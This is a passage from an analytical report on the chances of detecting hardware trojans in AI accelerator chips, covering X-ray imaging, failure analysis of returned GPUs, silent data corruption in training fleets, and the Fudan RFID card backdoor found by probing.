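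X-ray ptychography is one method that might eventually do so. A narrow X-ray beam passes through a small spot on the sample, and a detector records the pattern of scattered rays. The beam then moves to an overlapping spot, and the process repeats across the sample. Each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, so a computer can reconstruct an image that fits all of them. Since no lens forms the image, lens imperfections cannot blur it. Repeating the measurements from many angles produces a three-dimensional image.

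*High-resolution three-dimensional imaging of topological textures in single-diamond networks* (2023) cites work that imaged chips in three dimensions at a resolution of 14.6 nm. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) cites a newer variant, burst ptychography, with a resolution of 4 nm. The finest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nm, so each wire and each gap is about 16 nm wide. A resolution of 14.6 nm would barely separate these wires, but 4 nm should separate them easily.

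Speed is the bigger problem. In the 2023 work on diamond-shaped networks, the sample was a gold structure 8 micrometers across and 0.6 micrometers thick, or about 30 cubic micrometers. Measuring it from 2,400 angles took 35 hours. At that rate, covering the area of an H100 die would take about 65,000 years, and RAVEN's target was more than 100,000 times faster. The comparison is unfair, because the researchers wanted a very detailed image of a tiny object and had no reason to hurry, but it gives an idea of how far an experiment on a small sample is from inspecting a whole accelerator.

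Another difficulty is that chips are thin but wide, so X-rays have trouble passing through them edge-on. Ptycho-laminography gets around this by sending the beam through at an angle. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes measurements on a chip made with 16 nm technology, using 2,000 scans with 200 beam positions each, or 400,000 scattering patterns. The reconstruction used three-dimensional pixels 27.2 nm wide, although earlier work had reported a resolution of 19 nm. Because the beam never passes through the chip edge-on, some information is missing and the boundaries between layers remain ambiguous.

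*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) explains that imaging time grows steeply with volume, because the instrument has to scan both across the sample and through many angles. It proposes machine learning to reconstruct chips from fewer measurements. However, a model that fills gaps using what it learned from ordinary circuits might miss a trojan by reconstructing an ordinary circuit in its place.

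Ptychography at this resolution also requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The laminography team used the Swiss Light Source, where an inspector would have to compete with scientists for time. Instruments that fit in an ordinary laboratory show less detail. The resolution reported in the 2026 detector work is about 77 to 82 nm for wiring, which is too coarse for the finest layers of an accelerator, though it might reveal changes in the thicker wires higher up.

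X-rays are useful for finding trojans mainly because they show the wiring, which the Bochum comparison did not cover. They would probably not reveal a change made only in the doping.

### What a friendly government can see

A government on good terms with the designer could ask for the layout file, but the military's experience with a custom chip for GPS receivers suggests that it might not get the whole file. That program required its vendors to hand over all their design information and share it with JFAC. According to Coleman's panel, important licensed blocks were still missing because of confidentiality agreements and disputes over data rights, and this limited JFAC's ability to rebuild and verify the design. The military would have less bargaining power over a commercial accelerator, because it doesn't commission the chip.

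The file would also be of limited use if the trojan entered earlier. Coleman's panel considered mask making and wafer processing the least vulnerable stages for advanced chips, rating the risk of tampering there as medium to low, compared with high for design, packaging and testing. Advanced foundries are highly automated, and the panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip there without anyone noticing.

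This conflicts with the view of Dorschel and colleagues that the hand-off to the foundry is the weakest point. The panel had broad expertise, and some members worked in the chip industry and knew how foundries operate. But its ratings are expert judgments that it didn't test by trying to insert a trojan. The attackers in Knechtel and colleagues' contest did insert trojans, but they didn't have to get past a foundry's security. A trojan may be easy to fit into a layout even if few people have the opportunity to put it there.

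If the panel is right, a trojan is more likely to enter during design than at the foundry. A friendly government could still have an advantage, because it could ask to see the original design code and question the engineers about any block they cannot explain.

### The summons over the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over Chinese officials' concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. The H20 is a Hopper-generation accelerator that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The US government had lifted a block on its sale about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

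Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the Chinese regulator told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting material. According to the English version of the regulator's reasoning in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

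Neither point is evidence of what is inside an H20. If lawmakers were still asking for tracking features, many chips presumably didn't have them yet, and a company can develop a technology without putting it in a particular product. A feature required by a public law also wouldn't be a secret trojan, although a Chinese customer might dislike it just as much.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. It later published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that hidden controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." The denial doesn't prove that the chips have no backdoor, since a company that had installed one would probably deny it too. Nvidia's management might also not know about a trojan added by a supplier or a single employee. But there is a commercial reason to believe Nvidia, which could lose customers around the world if a deliberate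 backdoor were proven.

The summons was a fairly mild step. Geopolitechs explains that the cybersecurity law allows officials to call in a company when they find a significant risk, and that companies faced fines of no more than 500,000 yuan for violations like these. A formal security review could do much more damage. The regulator opened one into the American memory maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and announced on May 21 that the company had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products. Nvidia was not under formal review at the time of the summons.

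Within two weeks of the summons, on August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned about backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese ones. The authorities may have been worried about the H20 or may have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, and the two motives are hard to separate.

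As of December 2026, no published image, measurement or test result shows a backdoor in the H20. The material Nvidia handed over isn't publicly known either. The allegation therefore shouldn't count as the discovery of a trojan.

The lack of evidence for a backdoor is slightly reassuring. Chinese officials were trying to persuade companies not to buy the chip in 2025, and a convincing laboratory result would have helped them. However, they might have kept such a result secret to protect their methods, or they might never have looked closely.

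### A rival state as an inspector

China has a motive to search American accelerators and can obtain them. Nvidia sold the H20 there legally, and other models arrive despite export controls. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports a recent example. China also has synchrotrons and a large chip industry with its own microscopes and failure analysts. Most observers believe the H20 uses the same main die as the H100. If so, a Chinese laboratory that opened an H20 would be examining the same die design used in American data centers.

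A state examining the chips would normally lack the layout file. Its analysts would have to steal the file, or reconstruct the circuit and decide which unexplained parts were malicious. A state can assign far more people to that work than a university can.

A rival state that found a trojan might also keep the discovery secret. An American laboratory would have some of the same reasons for secrecy, but it would also have to protect the thousands of American companies that use the chip. It would probably tell the designer, and the discovery would then be hard to keep secret because so many people would know about it.

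The following example applies the exposure model to these differences, using assumed numbers. The rival state inspects the accelerator once a year. The friendly program concentrates on military parts, so it inspects the accelerator once every ten years. Each inspection covers half the circuit. The friendly program is better at recognizing a trojan because it has design data.

| | Rival state | Friendly program |
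|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the circuit examined | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of recognizing a trojan there | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of publishing convincing evidence | 10% | 50% |
| Discovered within five years | 39% | 14% |
| Exposed within five years | 5% | 7% |

With these numbers, the rival is almost three times as likely to find the trojan, but slightly less likely to expose it. Together, the two governments would add 0.025 per year to λ, which is about 200 times the estimate for circuit extraction by teardown firms but only an eighth of the 0.2 in the original example. The result depends heavily on the rival's willingness to publish. Raising it from 10% to 50% would increase the rival's five-year chance of exposing the trojan from 5% to 22%.

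A rival also has a credibility problem. Many people outside China would suspect a political motive behind an announcement from Beijing, so other laboratories would have to confirm the finding on their own chips.

The chance also depends on who planted the trojan. If Chinese agents planted it through a supplier, Chinese laboratories would have a strong reason not to disclose it, leaving only the American program's chance of 0.015 per year. If an American agency planted it with the designer's help, American government inspectors would be unlikely to publish it, leaving the Chinese laboratories' chance of 0.01 per year.

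## Failed accelerators returned from data centers

A vendor can get its broken accelerators back and usually has the layout file, so failure analysis seems a promising way to find a trojan, but vendors examine few broken chips closely. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it finds back to vendors for detailed analysis, and that the vendors could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the chips they received.

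### From the cluster to the laboratory

Training a large model ties thousands of accelerators together, and one faulty chip can stop them all. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions in a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks beside the main die | 155 | 22.9% |
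| Devices on the PCIe connection, including some GPUs | 122 | 18.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Memory on the GPU die | 8 | 1.2% |
| Everything else (software, network, maintenance and so on) | 306 | 45.1% |

Engineers have little reason to examine the logic on the main die when a memory stack fails. Only 87 interruptions, or 13%, came from faulty computation or numerical errors, and Meta traced the 37 numerical cases to seven servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on its predecessor, the A100.

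The operator takes the suspect server out of the job and runs diagnostic software on it. Nvidia uses the result of one such program to decide whether a GPU qualifies for return, according to its *RMA Policy* (return merchandise authorization). Some faults never lead to a return. For example, a Blackwell GPU can switch to a spare memory channel if it has one. If a GPU qualifies, Nvidia may ship a replacement first, and the customer then has 10 days to send back the broken unit. Nvidia wants to reproduce each failure and find its root cause, according to its customer guide *RMA Process* (2023).

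A vendor's engineers often try to reproduce a failure by rerunning the factory tests at unusual voltages, temperatures and speeds. They usually can't run the customer's full workload, for technical, logistical and legal reasons, and defective chips often pass the factory tests again.

If the chip does fail, the engineers must locate the fault. Modern chips contain scan chains, which connect the storage elements so that a tester can load a pattern, let the logic run briefly and read out the result. Software works backward from the wrong bits to a short list of suspect cells and wires. Analysts can shorten the list by looking through the back of the die for unusual heat or light. In a few cases they cut into the chip at that spot and examine it with an electron microscope. A fault that appears only under a real workload is much harder to locate, because billions of clock cycles can pass between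 the first wrong bit and the first visible symptom. Mitra and colleagues report that diagnosing a returned chip takes many engineers several months and often fails.

Google replaces about 5,000 of every million chips over their lifetime because of manufacturing defects that the factory tests missed. This figure covers ordinary processors as well as accelerators. Google selects the most interesting cases for analysis, so the analyzed chips are not a random sample. The last column below assumes that Google sends the full 10% of replaced chips for analysis, or 500 of every million chips.

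| Result of the vendor's analysis | Share | Chips per million in use, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor could not reproduce the fault | 36% | 180 |
| Chip failed a test it had passed when new | 29% | 145 |
| Vendor developed a new test for the defect | 18% | 90 |
| Vendor knew its tests had a gap but couldn't close it | 10% | 50 |
| Chip suffered damage on the way to the vendor | 7% | 35 |

Mitra and colleagues do not report how many of these chips the vendors physically opened, and no operator or vendor appears to have published this figure for accelerators. The table suggests an upper limit of 285 chips per million, or about 6% of those Google replaced, because cutting into a chip only makes sense when analysts have a fault to look for. The true share is probably far lower, since the vendor may already learn what it needs from a failed electrical test.

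### What analysts see when they open the chip

Suppose the analysts expose a square 10 micrometers on each side around the fault. An H100's main die has room for about 8 million such squares. If the trojan fills a square of the same size and is unrelated to the fault, the chance that the two squares overlap even partly is about one in 2 million.

The analysts would have a much better chance of finding the trojan if a manufacturing defect inside it made the chip fail, because their search for the fault would lead them to it. If they compared the image with the layout file, they might notice cells that the file doesn't contain, provided that the trojan was added after the designer handed the file over.

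A manufacturing defect would rarely land inside a small trojan. At Google's rate, 5 million accelerators would include about 25,000 with manufacturing defects. If defects fall evenly across the die, one in 8 million lands inside the trojan, so the chance of even one doing so in the whole fleet is about 0.3%. For a trojan of a million transistors, which would take up about a hundred times the area, the chance would be about 27%.

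### Who examines the chips

Nearly all of this work takes place at the vendor or at companies the vendor hires. If the engineers suspect a manufacturing problem, they may also ask the foundry for help. Somebody at any of these organizations could have inserted the trojan. An attacker at the foundry might be able to explain away an odd image or prevent anyone from taking one. Discovery is most likely when the trojan was added at the foundry and the designer's own staff examine the chip using their own copy of the layout.

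Customers can do little to check the vendor's answer. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google could not infer much about the root causes of faults in its processors because it had no access to the test circuits that chipmakers use. Accelerator customers have a similar problem. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) lists 112 errors on one group of H100s, and 70 of them had a code that Nvidia's manual did not describe in detail, so an operator who sees it has to ask Nvidia what it means.

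Some repairers work outside the vendor's control. According to *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry* (2026), an anonymous research brief, about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repair A100s and H100s whose owners cannot return them because of US export controls. Each firm handles up to 500 GPUs a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. At those prices the firms can hardly afford to image transistors, but a laboratory could cheaply obtain the chips they fail to repair and image those.

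### Wrong results in large fleets

Most faults that interrupt a training job cause a crash or an error message, but in silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong result and gives no sign of it. A trojan designed to corrupt calculations would produce the same symptom once activated, so the methods operators use to find silent corruption might also find the trojan.

Hochschild and colleagues reported in 2021 that Google was seeing a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes similar faults among hundreds of thousands of machines, including one fault that made rows disappear from a database.

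Training runs then showed that accelerators also suffer silent data corruption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. Silent corruption caused only about 1.4% of the interruptions. In Meta's newer 32,000-GPU job the share was 5.5%, although that figure also includes numerical errors that were not silent.

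By July 2025, Meta (2025) had reported silent corruption on about one device in a thousand. Mitra and colleagues give the same rate for Google's fleet, ranging from 318 to 1,857 devices per million across 11 hardware platforms. They also added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators known to be defective and found a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days per chip.

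*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) is the most detailed published study of the faulty chips themselves. It examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Testing before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year in service. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many failed only on particular operations or values. One GPU miscalculated only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. When the engineers replayed the workload that had first raised an alarm, some GPUs failed every time, and others failed far less often than once in a million attempts.

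Operators of large fleets can find such defects because they have enough examples. If one accelerator in a thousand silently corrupts data, a laboratory with ten has about a 1% chance of owning a defective one. An operator with 100,000 has about a hundred defective ones, enough for its engineers to notice that strange results keep coming from the same machines. On one of Google's server platforms, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, while software that tracks crashes and other suspicious events found 49%.

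### Why a trojan in every chip does not stand out

Operators find a faulty chip by comparing it with others. Meta's engineers repeat a training step and check whether the result is the same. If it isn't, they run the same calculation on every GPU in the server, and remove the server if one GPU's result differs from all the others. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta also uses this check to screen new servers, and that it catches more than twice as much silent corruption there as the vendor's tool.

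ByteDance's system gives the same training data to two halves of the cluster and compares the results at several points in the model. When the results differ, it replays the calculation on the suspect group and on a healthy group, and looks for the first number that doesn't match. The system has dealt with 40 incidents, and engineers can usually resume training within an hour.

Suppose a batch of training data happens to activate a fleet-wide trojan, which changes one number. The engineers replay the batch on the same GPU, and the trojan makes the same change, so the GPU looks consistent. They then try a GPU of the same model that they believe is healthy, but it contains the same trojan and gives the same result. If they compare the outputs of eight such GPUs, all eight match and are wrong. The engineers would probably conclude that the hardware was fine and look for a software bug. According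 to Zheng and colleagues, engineers already tend to suspect software first, and often lose days or weeks looking for a bug there even when only one GPU is at fault.

Google's rule for finding defective processor cores has a similar weakness. It flags a core if most of a machine's crashes occur on it, but doesn't count repeated crashes in the same function, since a software bug usually causes these. A trojan that always disrupted the same function could therefore go unnoticed.

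The replay might also fail to activate the trojan, for example because the trigger depends on the exact timing of events inside the chip. The replay's result would then differ from the original, and the operator might return the chip. But the vendor's tests are unlikely to include the trigger either, so the chip would probably be among the 36% in which the vendor finds nothing wrong.

The effect might not be obvious in the finished model either. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by up to 10%, the training loss, a standard measure of the model's errors, initially shifted by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

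A comparison with a different chip design would be more useful, because the other design is unlikely to contain the same trojan. Meta trains dozens of models on both Nvidia and AMD accelerators and finds that the training loss agrees to within 0.3%. Such a comparison could expose a trojan that noticeably damaged every training run on one vendor's chips. It would miss a trojan that changed a few numbers, because the two designs round differently and engineers have to tolerate small discrepancies.

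Software can also calculate a reference for checking an accelerator's results. An accelerator spends much of its time multiplying matrices, and the column totals of the result can be calculated separately with less computation. If the two sets of totals differ by more than rounding allows, at least one entry is wrong. Meta lists checks built into the training algorithm among its defenses, though they add some overhead. If such a check failed on the same data on every chip of one model, engineers would have good reason to suspect the design, though they would probably consider an ordinary design error before a trojan.

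### Accidental activation

All these methods depend on something activating the trojan, which ordinary operation might do by chance. If a million chips each compared random data with the trigger pattern a billion times a second, the fleet would make 10^15 comparisons a second. A 64-bit pattern has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible values, so the average wait for a match somewhere in the fleet would be just over five hours. A 128-bit pattern has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the average wait would be about 10^16 years.

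| Chips | Average wait, 64-bit pattern | Average wait, 128-bit pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 585 years | 10^22 years |
| 1 million | 5 hours | 10^16 years |
| 5 million | 1 hour | 2 × 10^15 years |

A single chip would almost never encounter the 64-bit pattern, but across the whole fleet it would appear daily. The 128-bit pattern would almost never appear in a fleet of any realistic size.

Real data are far from random, however. Most numbers in a neural network are small, and many are exactly zero. Meta's recommendation models, for example, process sequences that are up to 95% sparse. Accelerators also reuse data constantly. A chip that serves a chatbot multiplies by the same stored weights for every user, and thousands of other chips may hold identical copies. Checking the same pattern against the trigger again does not increase the chance of a match.

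If only one comparison in a thousand involved a new pattern, the five-hour wait would become seven months, even if the new patterns were random. Real data would match a trigger pattern made up mostly of zeros almost at once, probably during the designer's own tests, but might never match one that ordinary calculations cannot produce. The random-data figure is therefore a poor prediction for any particular trojan.

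Activating a trojan doesn't expose it, either. In the 64-bit example, a million chips would have about 1,700 accidental activations a year. At the rates Mitra and colleagues report, about 1,000 of those chips would also have defects that silently corrupt data, each producing about eight wrong outputs a year. The activations would be hard to distinguish from these roughly 8,000 ordinary errors. Operators look for repeated errors on the same chip, which defects produce, but the trojan would activate on any given chip only once in 585 years on average. They would therefore have little reason to return a chip after a single activation. If the trojan leaked data instead of changing results, they might see no error at all.

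An operator could test the chips with random data. Meta already tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, although it warns that nobody can test all possible data values. Several hours of random inputs on a million chips could activate a trojan with a 64-bit trigger if the data reached the relevant circuit unchanged. The operator would still need to check the results against something other than another chip of the same model.

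### When a larger fleet helps

The yearly contribution of failure analysis to the exposure rate λ depends on how many chips analysts open and what they recognize. The following numbers are also assumptions. Five million chips are in service, and customers return 1% of them each year, or 50,000. Analysts open 0.1% of the returned chips down to the transistors, which makes 50. If each opened chip gives a one in 10,000 chance of recognizing the trojan, and recognition always leads to exposure, then

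λ = 5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.005 per year

The chance of exposure within five years is about 2.5%. The rate is one in a billion per year for each chip in service, a fifth of the rate assumed earlier for failures and accidental activation together.

The 1% return rate is plausible but uncertain. Google's figure of 0.5% covers a chip's whole lifetime, but counts only manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The Llama 3 log is evidence for a higher rate. It lists roughly 246 GPU-related interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs. If each interruption involved a different GPU, that would amount to about 10% of the GPUs per year. But many of those GPUs probably went back into service, and some may have caused several interruptions.

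The one in 10,000 chance of recognition looks too high for a small trojan. If analysts expose only a small square around an unrelated fault, the chance that the square overlaps the trojan is one in 2 million, and λ falls to 0.000025 even if they recognize any trojan they see. The vendor may also keep a discovery secret, which would lower λ further.

With these percentages fixed, λ grows in proportion to the fleet. But laboratory capacity is limited, so the last column below assumes that laboratories can open at most 50 chips a year.

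| Chips in service | Returned per year | Opened, at 0.1% of returns | λ without a limit | λ with a limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

The limited case is probably closer to reality for a mature accelerator. When one diagnosis takes many engineers several months, a vendor that receives twice as many broken chips is likely to be choosier about which ones it studies, and it has less to learn from each additional return. According to the anonymous brief on returns, technicians can start repairing a unit immediately if its serial number is linked to a known type of failure. Even if analysts opened more chips with the same fault, they would keep looking at the same part of the die.

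A larger fleet helps analysts find a trojan most when a chip is new and its failures are unfamiliar, because each new type of fault can lead them to examine a different part of the chip. It also helps when accidental activations are rare enough that engineers can investigate each one. If activations already occur every few hours, doubling the fleet mostly doubles the number of unexplained errors that the same engineers have to investigate.

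## The backdoor in Fudan's RFID cards

Researchers can also examine a chip by sending it commands through its normal connections, which is far cheaper than opening it. In 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security firm Quarkslab found a backdoor this way in the FM11RF08S, a chip for contactless access cards. The chip accepts a secret key that is the same on practically every card of that model. He then found a similar key in an older version of the chip and in old chips from two other manufacturers, NXP and Infineon.

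Nobody has shown that anyone added the feature with malicious intent, so it may not be a hardware trojan. But it resembles a fleet-wide trojan because every chip of that model has it, and the public did not know about it for years.

### What the chip does

RFID (radio-frequency identification) cards communicate by radio with a reader in a door or ticket gate. Philips, whose chip business is now NXP, launched the MIFARE Classic family of RFID cards in 1994. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese chip designer, makes compatible chips without a license. Hotels, offices and public transport companies use such cards. Meijer and Verdult's *Ciphertext only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015) also lists ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations as users.

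A typical card divides its memory into 16 sectors, each with two keys chosen by the card's owner. A reader must prove it has the right key before it can read a sector. Someone who learns all 32 keys can copy the card.

The cards' encryption is weak. Researchers worked out the secret cipher in 2008 and then published several ways to recover the keys from a card without access to a reader. These attacks exploit the numbers that a card generates each time a reader logs in. In 2020 Fudan released the FM11RF08S, which repeats an encrypted number where other cards send a new one, so an attacker learns nothing new by trying again. This defeated every known attack that used only the card.

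### How probing exposed the backdoor

Teuwen (2024) writes in *MIFARE Classic* that he got a couple of these cards in 2020 and noticed that the existing attacks failed, but did not study the cards seriously. Around 2022, members of an online RFID hacking group began to study the unusual protection, which they mentioned more than 350 times as the cards became more common. In late 2023, one of them, Augusto Zanellato, suggested that the card might be an FM11RF08S, but the suggestion attracted little attention.

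Teuwen then ordered some FM11RF08S cards online, and the seller told him about a Fudan phone app that checks whether a card is genuine. The app identified his 2020 samples as FM11RF08S chips, so he could start work before the order arrived.

Teuwen's first attack worked only on keys that an owner had reused in several places. That didn't satisfy him, so he tried fuzzing, which means sending a device unexpected inputs and watching how it reacts. A one-byte command has only 256 possible values, and the card should have accepted very few of them. It also answered a group of undocumented login commands, and the keys he had set failed on some of these. He guessed that those commands needed a hidden key that was the same throughout the card. His first attack, designed for repeated keys, recovered it in two minutes. The key worked on every sector of every FM11RF08S he had.

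The hidden key let him read all the stored data, even where the owner's settings forbade it. The card still concealed the owner's keys, but the hidden key made them much easier to work out. Recovering all of them took between 40 seconds and 33 minutes in his tests. He found no way to change the data with the hidden key itself.

Teuwen did all this without imaging the silicon. Comparing images of the chip with its layout file, as in the Bochum study, probably wouldn't have revealed the backdoor anyway, because it was almost certainly part of Fudan's own design.

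He did need the cipher to be weak. His equipment could try about 150 keys per second on a card, so trying every possible key would have taken about 60,000 years. If the cipher had been strong, he could have reported that the chip answered some odd commands, but not what they gave access to.

### How long the backdoor stayed hidden

Quarkslab published the finding on August 20, 2024. The following table shows how many years passed between the earliest evidence for each chip and that date.

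| Chip | Earliest date | Evidence for the date | Years hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan FM11RF08S | 2020 | Release | About 4 |
| Fudan FM11RF08 | November 2007 | Archived copy of Fudan's website | Almost 17 |
| NXP MF1ICS5004 | Early 2001 | Production date stored on a card | 23 |
| NXP MF1ICS5003 | Spring 1998 | Production date stored on a card | 26 |
| Infineon SLE66R35 | Possibly 1996 | Stored data that may be a date | Up to 28 |

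The FM11RF08 dates from 2007 at the latest. A timeline in Teuwen's conference slides from October 2024 dates the chip to 2004, so the backdoor would have gone undiscovered for about 20 years if the first batches already had it. The Infineon date is the least certain, because Teuwen was not sure he had read the stored data correctly.

The backdoor in the FM11RF08S went undiscovered for four years, but hardly anyone examined the chip for about two of them. Once people took an interest, finding the backdoor took only about two more years. The backdoor in the older FM11RF08 went undiscovered for much longer, even though researchers published one attack after another on MIFARE Classic cards between 2007 and 2015. Those attacks worked on the older chip, so researchers had little reason to try undocumented commands as well. The new chip's better protection led Teuwen to look further, and once he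 knew which commands to try, he recovered the older chip's key immediately.

At the exposure rate of 0.2 per year assumed in the earlier example, a hidden feature would have a 45% chance of staying secret for four years but only about a 3% chance of staying secret for 17. The older backdoor's long life suggests the real rate was lower for most of that time. The five chips in the table are not five separate measurements, because one discovery exposed all their backdoors. If Teuwen had stopped after his first attack, all five might still be secret.

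Somebody else might have found them soon afterward. A couple of weeks after Teuwen submitted his paper to a conference, Nathan Nye independently shared the idea behind that first attack with the hacking group, along with working code. Several people also discovered Meltdown independently at about the same time.

Other researchers could check the finding on their own cards, and Teuwen added his tools to the open-source software for a popular RFID device. By September 6, researchers had found a third key in another Fudan chip, according to Quarkslab (2024). Volunteers tested more models, and Teuwen's slides from November add another Fudan chip, the FM1216-137, to the list. The slides also include one FM11RF08S that accepts the older key instead of the new one.

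### How many cards have it

SecurityWeek's *Major Backdoor in Millions of RFID Cards Allows Instant Cloning* puts the number of Fudan cards with the backdoor in the millions but gives no source for the figure. No more precise estimate appears to be public. Quarkslab found the cards in numerous hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and warned that many owners probably don't know they have Fudan chips. Teuwen's Infineon samples included transit cards from London, Warsaw, Tampere and Kharkiv.

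Sales figures don't give the number either. According to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics' *Annual Report 2025*, security and identification chips brought in about 855 million yuan that year, roughly a fifth of the company's revenue, but that category also includes bank cards, retail tags and chips for card readers.

The number of cards mattered mainly because it attracted attention. Teuwen needed only a few cards, but the hacking group discussed the chip more often as more members came across it. This supports the earlier suggestion that a larger fleet can indirectly lead more people to inspect it.

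### The manufacturers' response and the question of intent

Fudan appears to have made no public statement about the backdoor, and SecurityWeek's report contains no comment from the company. NXP had handled an earlier problem more openly. In December 2014, researchers at Radboud University told NXP about a new attack, and NXP released its *Security Statement on Crypto1 Implementations* (2015) on the day the researchers published the attack. That attack exploited a weakness in the cipher, which a company may find easier to discuss than a secret key.

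Translink, which runs the Dutch transit card, said that it knew about the finding and that its cards were safe, according to IO+'s *Chip hacking poses threat to public transport security* (2024). Translink gave no technical reason in the statement. The article is a weak source because an AI news editor wrote it and it suggests the Infineon SLE66R35 as a possible solution, although that chip is on Teuwen's list.

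The older key is the best clue to the backdoor's origin. Fudan probably didn't invent it, because NXP chips from 1998 accept the key, and they predate the earliest date for Fudan's FM11RF08 by several years. Teuwen also cites a 2001 patent application as a sign that Fudan knew how the cards' secret login procedure worked long before researchers made it public. The key may have belonged to a factory test or service function that spread as companies licensed or copied the design. NXP seems to have dropped the key in 2001. The next version of its chip answers the same unusual commands, but only with the owner's keys.

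The FM11RF08S is harder to explain as a leftover from an old design, because somebody gave it a new key and its other protections kept out almost everyone who didn't have that key. A deliberate backdoor would look like this, but Fudan could also have wanted to keep a service function and changed the key because the old one was in other companies' chips. Teuwen calls the feature a backdoor without saying who wanted it or why. As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that anyone used it against a card's owner before he published.

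### What carries over to accelerators

Unlike imaging, probing doesn't destroy the accelerator, so a researcher can test the same $25,000 GPU for months or rent one by the hour. Outsiders can't get a Google TPU to take apart, but they can rent one and send it instructions. However, cloud companies restrict the lowest-level commands, and a hidden feature might respond only to those.

An accelerator has far more possible inputs than an access card. It accepts programs, commands from its driver software and signals on debugging connections, and its response can depend on what it received earlier. The time needed to try everything grows very quickly with the length of a command:

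| Length of command | Possible values | Time to try them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, as on the card | 256 | Under a millisecond |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | About 585,000 years |

Researchers can start with commands close to the documented ones instead of trying every value. Teuwen found the hidden login commands this way, since they differed only slightly from the normal ones. Such a search would be very unlikely to find a trojan triggered by a long value unrelated to the documented commands.

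It would also be harder to tell whether an unexpected response from an accelerator mattered. A public standard and a short datasheet describe what a MIFARE-compatible card should do, so Teuwen could easily see that the extra commands did not belong. No complete public list of commands exists for an Nvidia or Google accelerator. Even on simpler chips, researchers can be too quick to call something a backdoor. In March 2025 the security firm Tarlogic used the term for undocumented commands in the ESP32, a widely used wireless chip, and then withdrew it, according to the chip's manufacturer (Espressif, 2025).

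Probing works best on features controlled by commands, such as a remote off switch or a way to read protected memory. It is much less likely to reveal a trojan that corrupts a calculation only when a rare pattern appears in the data.

Accelerator users have much more money than the volunteers who studied Fudan's cards. Cloud companies and AI developers employ engineers who know these chips in detail, and rival governments have a reason to look for hidden commands. But most of those engineers are trying to make the chips faster or more reliable, and could work around an odd response without asking what caused it. The volunteers wanted to get past the card chip's protection, so they kept trying after the usual methods failed. Accelerator owners already have full use of their chips, so fewer of them have a practical reason to be that persistent.

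## The undocumented registers in Apple's processors

Teuwen found the backdoor in Fudan's cards by looking for weaknesses, but a hidden feature in Apple's processors became public because someone used it against a company that could detect the attack. In 2023 the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky found spyware on its own employees' iPhones and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. That December, Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) reported that the spyware bypassed one of the iPhone's main defenses using hardware registers that appeared nowhere in Apple's firmware. There is no public evidence that anyone built the feature for spying.

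### What the registers could do

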